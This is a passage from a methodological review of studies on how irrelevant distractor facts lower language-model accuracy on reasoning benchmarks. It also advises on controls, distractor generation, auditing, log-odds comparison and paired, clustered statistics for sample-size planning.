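| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability doesn't protect models from distraction, because the differences between the drops in accuracy aren't statistically significant. In relative terms, though, models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers, while those with no reasoning mode lost 31%. The red herring lowered accuracy without increasing the models' use of resources, so distraction doesn't always make answers longer.

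This loss contrasts with the results on the audited school maths questions, where irrelevant statements had no measurable effect. The difference may arise because graduate economics is harder, and choosing the wrong method at the start makes the later steps wrong. But Akimitsu keeps the problems private to stop models training on them and supplies them only on request, so few outsiders can check whether some of the distractors are ambiguous, as many in the GSM-NoOp replication were.

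Akimitsu found that accuracy fell most, by 17.6 points, on the quarter of problems that models rated easiest, and least, by 6.1 points, on the quarter they rated hardest. Rodionov and colleagues found losses mainly on medium and hard problems. The two studies define difficulty differently. Rodionov and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model solved them, while Akimitsu asked each model to rate a problem without letting it solve the problem. Those ratings correlated with accuracy at only −0.19. Models also never solved 42% of the problems they rated hardest, even without a red herring, so accuracy on those couldn't fall further. When Akimitsu excluded all never-solved cases, the trend weakened and was only marginally significant.

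### Newer models in very long contexts

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models received lists of scientific papers with their references and typically had to determine whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. Tran and Saparov filled the context up to 200,000 tokens with one of five kinds of distractor: Linux source code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages, or additional groups of papers that cite one another.

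Scores did not differ significantly between any two kinds of distractor for any of the three models compared. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 41% and 50% across the kinds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash between 72% and 88%. Each condition had at most 100 problems, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Tran and Saparov's results do not show that newer models are immune to distractors that resemble the relevant material. Every problem already contained at least one unconnected group of 100 to 250 papers, whatever else they added. If the first few related passages cause most of the harm, as Gao and colleagues found, adding more would change little. Tran and Saparov also included no version without distractors, so their results cannot be used to measure any drop in accuracy.

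More reasoning helped one of the three models tested at different reasoning settings. Luna's score rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, using about eight times as many output tokens. At high effort, it correctly answered ten questions it had missed at low effort and missed none it had answered correctly, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and a small Qwen3.5 model didn't improve reliably.

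Luna's main weakness was stopping early. It scored 68% on multiple-choice questions. When Tran and Saparov added an incorrect option to every question, saying that none of the papers could be reached, Luna chose it on 85 of 100 questions and scored 14%. It also wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Luna's errors seem to come more from stopping the search early than from using a wrong fact in a calculation, and the irrelevant papers may contribute simply by making the search longer.

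### Rewarding a model for finding the useful material

The NoisyBench researchers tried to train models to resist distraction. They built a separate set of training questions with distractors, and with hints that contain useful background but not the answer. Their method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. The model gets one reward for a correct answer and another for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its response. A second model judges whether that part matches the reference.

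The table gives ordinary means over the six question-answering and reasoning tests with resembling material, in per cent, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | No training | Special prompt | Imitating example answers | Reward for the answer only | Both rewards (RARE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.2 | 23.0 | 15.0 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19.8 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 32.9 | 32.3 |
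| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.2 | 47.6 | 27.9 | 46.6 | 48.9 |

RARE improved all three models by 4 to 13 points. Rewarding the useful extract added 2 to 3 points beyond the answer reward for the Qwen models and nothing for the DeepSeek model. The published gain for the DeepSeek model is 306%, but this is again based on a harmonic mean, and much of it comes from a tool-use score that rose from 0.8% to 7.2%. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 after RARE, but the eleven scores in the same row have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, which makes the gain 25% instead of the published 55%.

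RARE reportedly reduced the proportion of chains of thought that followed a distractor, which is more direct evidence of resistance to distraction than the accuracy scores. But it also raised accuracy on questions without distractors, so some of the improvement on questions with them must come from answering questions better in general. Comparing how much distractors lowered accuracy before and after training would show how much of the improvement is resistance to distraction.

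## How to separate distraction from added complexity

An evaluator who adds distractor facts almost always changes something else too. This table compares eight of the experiments described so far:

| Experiment | Varied | Held fixed | Also changed | Check for irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, by Shi and colleagues | Topic, names and number in one added sentence | Base problem, position of the sentence | Length, slightly | By hand |
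| GSM-NoOp, by Mirzadeh and colleagues | Presence of one tempting statement | Template | Meaning of some questions | None reported for the statements |
| GSM-DC, by Yang and colleagues | Number of distractors, depth | Solution path | Length, number of quantities a model could calculate | By construction |
| CogniLoad, by Kaiser and colleagues | Share of relevant updates | Total number of updates | Number of relevant updates | By construction |
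| MultiZebraLogic, by Bruun and Smart | 0, 1 or 5 red herrings | Real clues | Length, familiarity of the format | By construction, but one clue was ambiguous |
| Related passages, by Gao and colleagues | Share of passages on the question's topic | Length, useful passage | Possibly search rank and rival statements | A language model looked for the right answer only |
| Unconnected rules, by Islam and colleagues | Number of rules | Four-step chain | Length | By construction |
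| NoisyBench, in *Lost in the Noise* | Kind of added text | Question | Length, truth of the text, rival statements | Two language-model checks |

Only Gao and colleagues compared distractors with neutral filler of the same length, but most of their questions need just one fact. The other studies can't fully separate the effect of irrelevant content from the effect of more text.

### Whether ruling out a fact counts as work

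The argument for attributing the whole accuracy drop to distraction is that distractor facts leave the answer and its derivation unchanged. By this reasoning, a solver has no more work to do than before, so if its accuracy falls, the added facts must have misled it.

The opening premise is true by definition. The claim that the solver has no more work to do depends on the fact. In the shelf problem, the red shelf holds 4 books, the blue one 7, and the green one, which the question asks about, 14. Here are three sentences that someone might add:

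> A coffee in the library café costs 3 euros.
>
> The white shelf holds 5 more books than the blue shelf.
>
> If the blue shelf holds more than 8 books, the green shelf holds 2 extra books.

A solver can dismiss the coffee price immediately, because the question is about books and no number of books depends on the price. If the price lowers accuracy more than neutral filler of the same length does, it has distracted the model. Yang and colleagues note that psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who get slower and less accurate in the flanker task as the number of distractors rises. In that task, people identify a target letter among others they should ignore, without having to search for it.

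Islam and colleagues came close to testing facts of this kind. Their distractor rules use random labels that appear nowhere in the real chain, so a solver never needs them. Nine of their 16 models stayed at 95% or above with up to 128 such rules. Phi-4-mini fell to 80% at 128, although it had scored 100% on a chain of 128 relevant rules with no distractors. The two texts are almost equally long, and the one with distractors needs far fewer steps, so neither length nor depth explains the fall. But each score comes from 20 trials, and chance could produce a gap of four errors. The correct answer was also "True" every time, so a model that always answered "True" would have scored 100% with any number of distractors.

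The white shelf is a less clear case. A solver who works backward from the green shelf doesn't need to calculate that the white one holds 12 books, so the extra step is avoidable. A model that calculates it anyway and then adds the 12 to the total has been distracted. But the question comes last, so a model can't use it to pick out the relevant facts while reading them. An evaluator could put the question at the start as well and see whether the drop shrinks.

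The conditional rule is different because the solver has to check it whatever strategy it uses. The green shelf holds 14 books only if the rule doesn't apply, and to know that, the solver has to compare the blue shelf's 7 books with 8. Deleting the rule leaves the answer at 14 but removes this comparison from a complete derivation. Strictly speaking, then, a rule whose condition isn't met adds a reasoning step and isn't a distractor fact. CogniLoad's irrelevant updates work in much the same way, which may be why its regression suggested that an irrelevant update lowers accuracy about as much as a relevant one.

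Such checks take a perfect solver more time but don't make it less accurate. A fallible solver also makes mistakes on them. If it gets each comparison wrong 1% of the time, ten rules that never fire will make it lose about 10% of its correct answers. It would lose just as many on ten comparisons that the answer depended on, so this loss isn't distraction. If the same solver lost 25% on the ten irrelevant rules, the extra 15% would need another explanation, and distraction would be the obvious one.

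Whether a drop in accuracy shows distraction depends on the kind of distractor. If a solver can dismiss the added facts at sight, an evaluator only needs to subtract the effect of the added length. If ruling them out takes inference, the evaluator also needs to know how much accuracy drops when solving the problem requires the same amount of extra inference.

### Four versions of each problem

An experiment that measures all of this needs four versions of every base problem:

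| Version | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Three relevant facts | How many books does the green shelf hold? | 14 |
| Filler | The same facts, plus neutral sentences | The same | 14 |
| Distractors | The same facts, plus distractors as long as the filler | The same | 14 |
| Extra steps | Identical to the distractor version | How many books do the green and white shelves hold together? | 26 |

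The number of relevant facts k and the reasoning depth are the same in the first three rows. The difference in performance between base and filler measures the effect of length, and the difference between filler and distractors measures the effect of content. The last version keeps the distractor text and changes only the question, so that the white shelf matters. If a model does worse on the distractor version than on this one, ignoring the facts about the white shelf is harder for the model than using them.

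The version with extra steps is the least exact control, because problems with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, an obvious measure of size did not increase from the easy to the hard level. Asking several questions about each text, each requiring a different number of the former distractors, would help.

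The filler should be ordinary, visible sentences that contain no quantities and no names from the problem. Hidden filler and long runs of whitespace are poor substitutes because both can hurt a model's performance for reasons unrelated to length.

Sentences should appear in random order, with filler and distractors in the same positions. GSM-IC always put its irrelevant sentence just before the question, where a model may give it extra weight, so its results combine the effects of irrelevance and position. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a generator, iGSM, that states one quantity per sentence in random order. In a puzzle like CogniLoad, order determines the answer, so an evaluator can't shuffle the finished text but can randomise where the irrelevant updates fall.

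### Generating the distractors

A program that builds a problem can make the distractors from the same parts. *QMFOL* makes near-copies of real rules. It also takes a property from the problem and adds a rule that links it to one to four new properties, which lead to a dead end.

Generators can leave clues that reveal which facts are distractors. In CogniLoad, an irrelevant update never assigns an attribute the value that the person in the question already has, so any update that does must be relevant. This clue is probably too obscure to matter much, but an evaluator could check for larger ones by training a small classifier to pick out the distractors from their wording alone. If the classifier succeeds, the distractors are easier to dismiss than they look.

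Templates and programs produce stiff prose, which is one reason to have a language model write the distractors. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, did this for GSM8K with GPT-3.5-turbo. They split the job into five prompts:

1. Add one irrelevant condition without changing the solution.
2. Check that it introduces a new value or quantitative relationship.
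3. Check that it makes the problem harder.
4. Check that it fits the story and relates to things already in it.
5. Check that it doesn't change the reasoning, make a pronoun ambiguous or announce its own irrelevance.

If a condition fails a check, the model explains why, and the explanation is included in the prompt for a new condition. Llama2-7B scored 40.2% on the resulting problems, compared with 62.0% on the originals.

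The loop catches real mistakes. In one problem, Betty is saving for a wallet, and the added condition gave her another $2 from her grandparents. The checker rejected it because it lowered the amount she still needed from $5 to $3. The checker also rejected a condition that gave a car salesman 12 bonus points, at one point per two cars, because this conflicted with the 27 cars he sold in the rest of the problem.

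Other printed examples show why language-model checks aren't enough. In one, Mark's garden has 10 yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together, for a total of 35. With the added condition that there are half as many trees as flowers, the garden would have 17½ trees. In another, the checker rejected a service fee in a lottery problem, but in its explanation it referred to a serial number that isn't in the problem, then called the condition "non-trivial yet irrelevant", which is what the prompts asked for.

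The prompts also allow some added complexity. The difficulty check accepts a problem that "decomposes conditions or values with additional solution steps", so some accepted problems may take more steps to solve than the originals. In the opening prompt's worked example, five friends pay a $5 service fee if their bill is over $26. The bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but a solver has to add up the whole bill to find that out.

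The large accuracy drop, which Yang, Li and colleagues take as a sign of quality, could also come from conditions that are ambiguous or that change the answer. The wallet problem contradicts their argument that telling the model to preserve the solution makes further verification unnecessary.

*Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran et al., 2025) introduced GSM-8K-Adv and reports that adversarial numerical noise lowered accuracy on word problems by a relative average of about 26%. A later paper that introduces a harder set criticises GSM-8K-Adv because its distractors are too easy to dismiss, such as the humidity in a pet shop when the question is about cats. Llama2-7B lost only 5.8 points on GSM-8K-Adv, compared with 21.8 on the newer set. The newer set is better as a hard test, but a distractor like the humidity is more useful for measuring distraction, because a solver can rule it out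 without doing any work.

### Checking the problems and the answers

An evaluator should check every altered problem with both a solver and human readers, because each can catch errors that the other misses. A solver can calculate the answer with and without the distractor facts, confirm that the two answers match, and search for contradictions and shortcuts. But someone must first translate the problem into a formal language, and the translation resolves any ambiguity in the wording. If the translator decides that smaller kiwis still count, the solver will count them and won't detect that the original wording was ambiguous.

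To catch ambiguity, at least two people should solve each altered problem without seeing the expected answer and say whether they would accept any other. This check matters because hardly any of the drop in accuracy remained after the audit of the rebuilt GSM-NoOp. The evaluator should discard bad problems before testing any model, because afterwards it is tempting to look for faults only in the problems that models fail.

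*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of misleading context, shows that such an audit can be small. Six people judged 150 items, two per item, and both approved 149. In the remaining item, it was unclear whether the Jamie Elliott in the question was the James Harry Elliott in the text. But the audit mostly covered the construction and grammar of the texts and did not fully assess the distractors.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) required in advance that fewer than 5% of the sampled distractor documents be relevant, which makes a bad result harder to excuse. A single language model, Claude, audited 100 documents and found none that were relevant. That result rules out a true rate above about 3% with 95% confidence, but only if Claude missed no relevant documents.

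The evaluator should also record which facts the model used. In a generated problem, a parser like the one in GSM-DC can spot a distractor in the written solution. Without relying on the written solution, the evaluator can change the distractor's number and see whether the answer changes. If the white shelf holds 9 more books than the blue one instead of 5, and the model's answer rises by 4, the model is using that fact. This test would miss errors like the one in GSM-IC's soap problem, where the irrelevant number never entered the calculation.

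Some errors occur because a model runs out of tokens, not because it was distracted or reasoned badly. Kaiser and colleagues counted these unfinished responses as wrong, while Islam and colleagues excluded them, which left one model with only three valid trials out of 20 on the longest chain. Researchers could avoid this choice by reporting accuracy both ways, along with the number of unfinished responses.

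Automatic scoring also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that searching for the expected answer as an exact string wrongly rejected 36 of 200 HotpotQA responses, for instance because a model had written "three" instead of "3". A language-model judge wrongly rejected only 17 of 400 responses across their four question sets. If distractors change how a model phrases its answers, strict string matching could show a drop in accuracy when there is none.

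### Comparing drops on a log-odds scale

In an invented example, a model solves 90% of the base problems, 86% with filler added, and 70% with distractors of the same length as the filler. The added length lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the distractors' content lowers it by another 16. These differences are a fair description of one set of problems, but they are hard to compare across sets that start at different accuracies, because a model at 99% has more correct answers to lose than a model at 60%.

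Log-odds reduce this problem. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Version | Accuracy p | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 90% | 9.0 | 2.20 |
| Filler | 86% | 6.1 | 1.82 |
| Distractors | 70% | 2.3 | 0.85 |

The total fall is 1.35, of which 0.38 comes from length and 0.97 from content. A fall of 0.97 means the distractors cut the odds to 38% of what they were with filler.

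The next table applies this effect to other starting accuracies. The last two columns instead assume that distractors make wrong a fixed share of the solutions that would have been right. In the example, this share is 16/86, or about 19%.

| Accuracy with filler | After a log-odds fall of 0.97 | Drop (points) | After losing 19% of right answers | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.4% | 1.6 | 80.6% | 18.4 |
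| 86% | 70% | 16 | 70% | 16 |
| 60% | 36% | 24 | 49% | 11 |
| 20% | 9% | 11 | 16% | 4 |

Suppose accuracy without distractors is 99% on two-step problems and 60% on five-step ones, and distractors lower it by 1.6 and 24 percentage points respectively. The two drops are about the same size in log-odds, so distractors and depth interact only when accuracy is measured in percentage points. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The steeper fall that GSM-DC reports for deeper problems could be partly an artefact of the scale, since deeper problems also start from a lower accuracy.

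Log-odds aren't a neutral scale either. If distractors ruin a fixed share of otherwise correct solutions, the drop in percentage points gets smaller as problems get harder, and an analysis in log-odds would show an interaction between distractors and difficulty that isn't part of the mechanism. Relative drops, like the 26% that Anantheswaran et al. report, are a natural measure if that mechanism is right. A relative drop of 26% takes a model from 95% to 70%, a fall of 2.08 in log-odds, or from 50% to 37%, a fall of 0.53.

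Log-odds also become unstable near 0% and 100%. In GSM-DC, Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1 both lost 24 percentage points of accuracy at depth 5, but in log-odds Grok-3-Beta lost 1.17 and GPT-4.1 lost 2.85. GPT-4.1 finished with 2 right answers out of 100. With 3 right answers, its log-odds loss would have been 2.43, and with 1 it would have been 3.55.

A better solution is to match the starting accuracies. An evaluator could make the short problems harder, for example by using larger numbers, until the model solves 80% of both the short and the long problems when they contain filler. If distractors then lower accuracy to 70% on the short problems and 55% on the long ones, the long ones have lost more on any scale that rises with accuracy. Matching also makes the short problems differ in another way, so it's worth trying more than one method of making them harder.

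### Pairing, clustering and sample size

Every version of a problem should go to the same model, so that the evaluator can compare them problem by problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the statistics for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same formulas work for one model on two versions. Let d be the score with filler minus the score with distractors on one problem. It is 1 if only the filler version is right, −1 if only the distractor version is right, and 0 otherwise. For n independent problems, the standard error of the average drop is

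SE = √(Var(d) / n).

To continue the invented example, suppose the model solves 19% of the problems with filler but not with distractors, and 3% with distractors but not with filler. The drop is again 16 points, and the variance of d is 0.19 + 0.03 − 0.16², or 0.194. With 200 problems, the standard error is 3.1 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give 4.1 points, because it ignores that the same problems tend to be hard in both versions.

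Problems from one template aren't independent. In GSM-IC, for example, a model that misunderstands one of the 100 base problems may fail hundreds of altered versions. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each template before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) · √( Σ over templates (Σ within template (dᵢ − d̄))² ),

where d̄ is the average of all the d's. On three real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors that were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones. The mixed-effects regression that Długosz and colleagues used deals with the same problem. Many evaluators still ignore it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Software for paired and clustered comparisons is available, for example in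 the Python library *evalci* (2026).

More versions of the same templates help less than one might expect. If the drops on two versions of one template have a correlation of r, then T templates with v versions each carry as much information as

T·v / (1 + (v − 1)·r)

independent problems. With 100 templates and an r of 0.3, ten versions each are worth 270 independent problems. Raising this to 581 versions each, about the number in GSM-IC, brings it only to 332, and it can never exceed 333. Writing new base problems is the only way past that limit.

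To choose a sample size, the evaluator decides on the smallest drop δ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent problems is about

n = 7.85 · Var(d) / δ².

Detecting the invented 16-point effect of content takes only about 60 problems. Detecting the 4-point effect of length takes about 480, if the model solves 7% of the problems only without filler and 3% only with it. Many of the experiments in the table could therefore detect a large effect of distractors but not measure the smaller effect of length that they would need to subtract from it.

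Small samples are especially misleading when researchers look for a model's breaking point. Islam and colleagues defined this as the smallest number of distractors at which accuracy over 20 trials fell below 95%, which takes only two errors. A model unaffected by distractors, with a constant accuracy of 97%, would still fall below 95% at one or more of their eight settings about 64% of the time.

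Repeating each question reduces the noise in the answers, but the evaluator should average the repeats and count them as one problem. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely next token, isn't a good substitute. Suppose a model answers in one word, and distractors lower its chance of the right answer from 90% to 60% on every problem. At temperature zero, it would get every problem right with or without distractors, so the measured drop would be zero. If the chance fell from 55% to 45%, the measured drop would be 100 percentage points.

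A test for an interaction needs the most data because it compares two drops, each with its own error. Suppose distractors lower accuracy by about 16 points, and the evaluator wants to know whether the drop is 8 points larger on deep problems than on shallow ones. Compared with measuring a single drop, the variance is twice as large and the difference to detect is half as large. The test therefore needs eight times as many problems at each depth, or about 480 instead of 60, whereas GSM-DC had 100.
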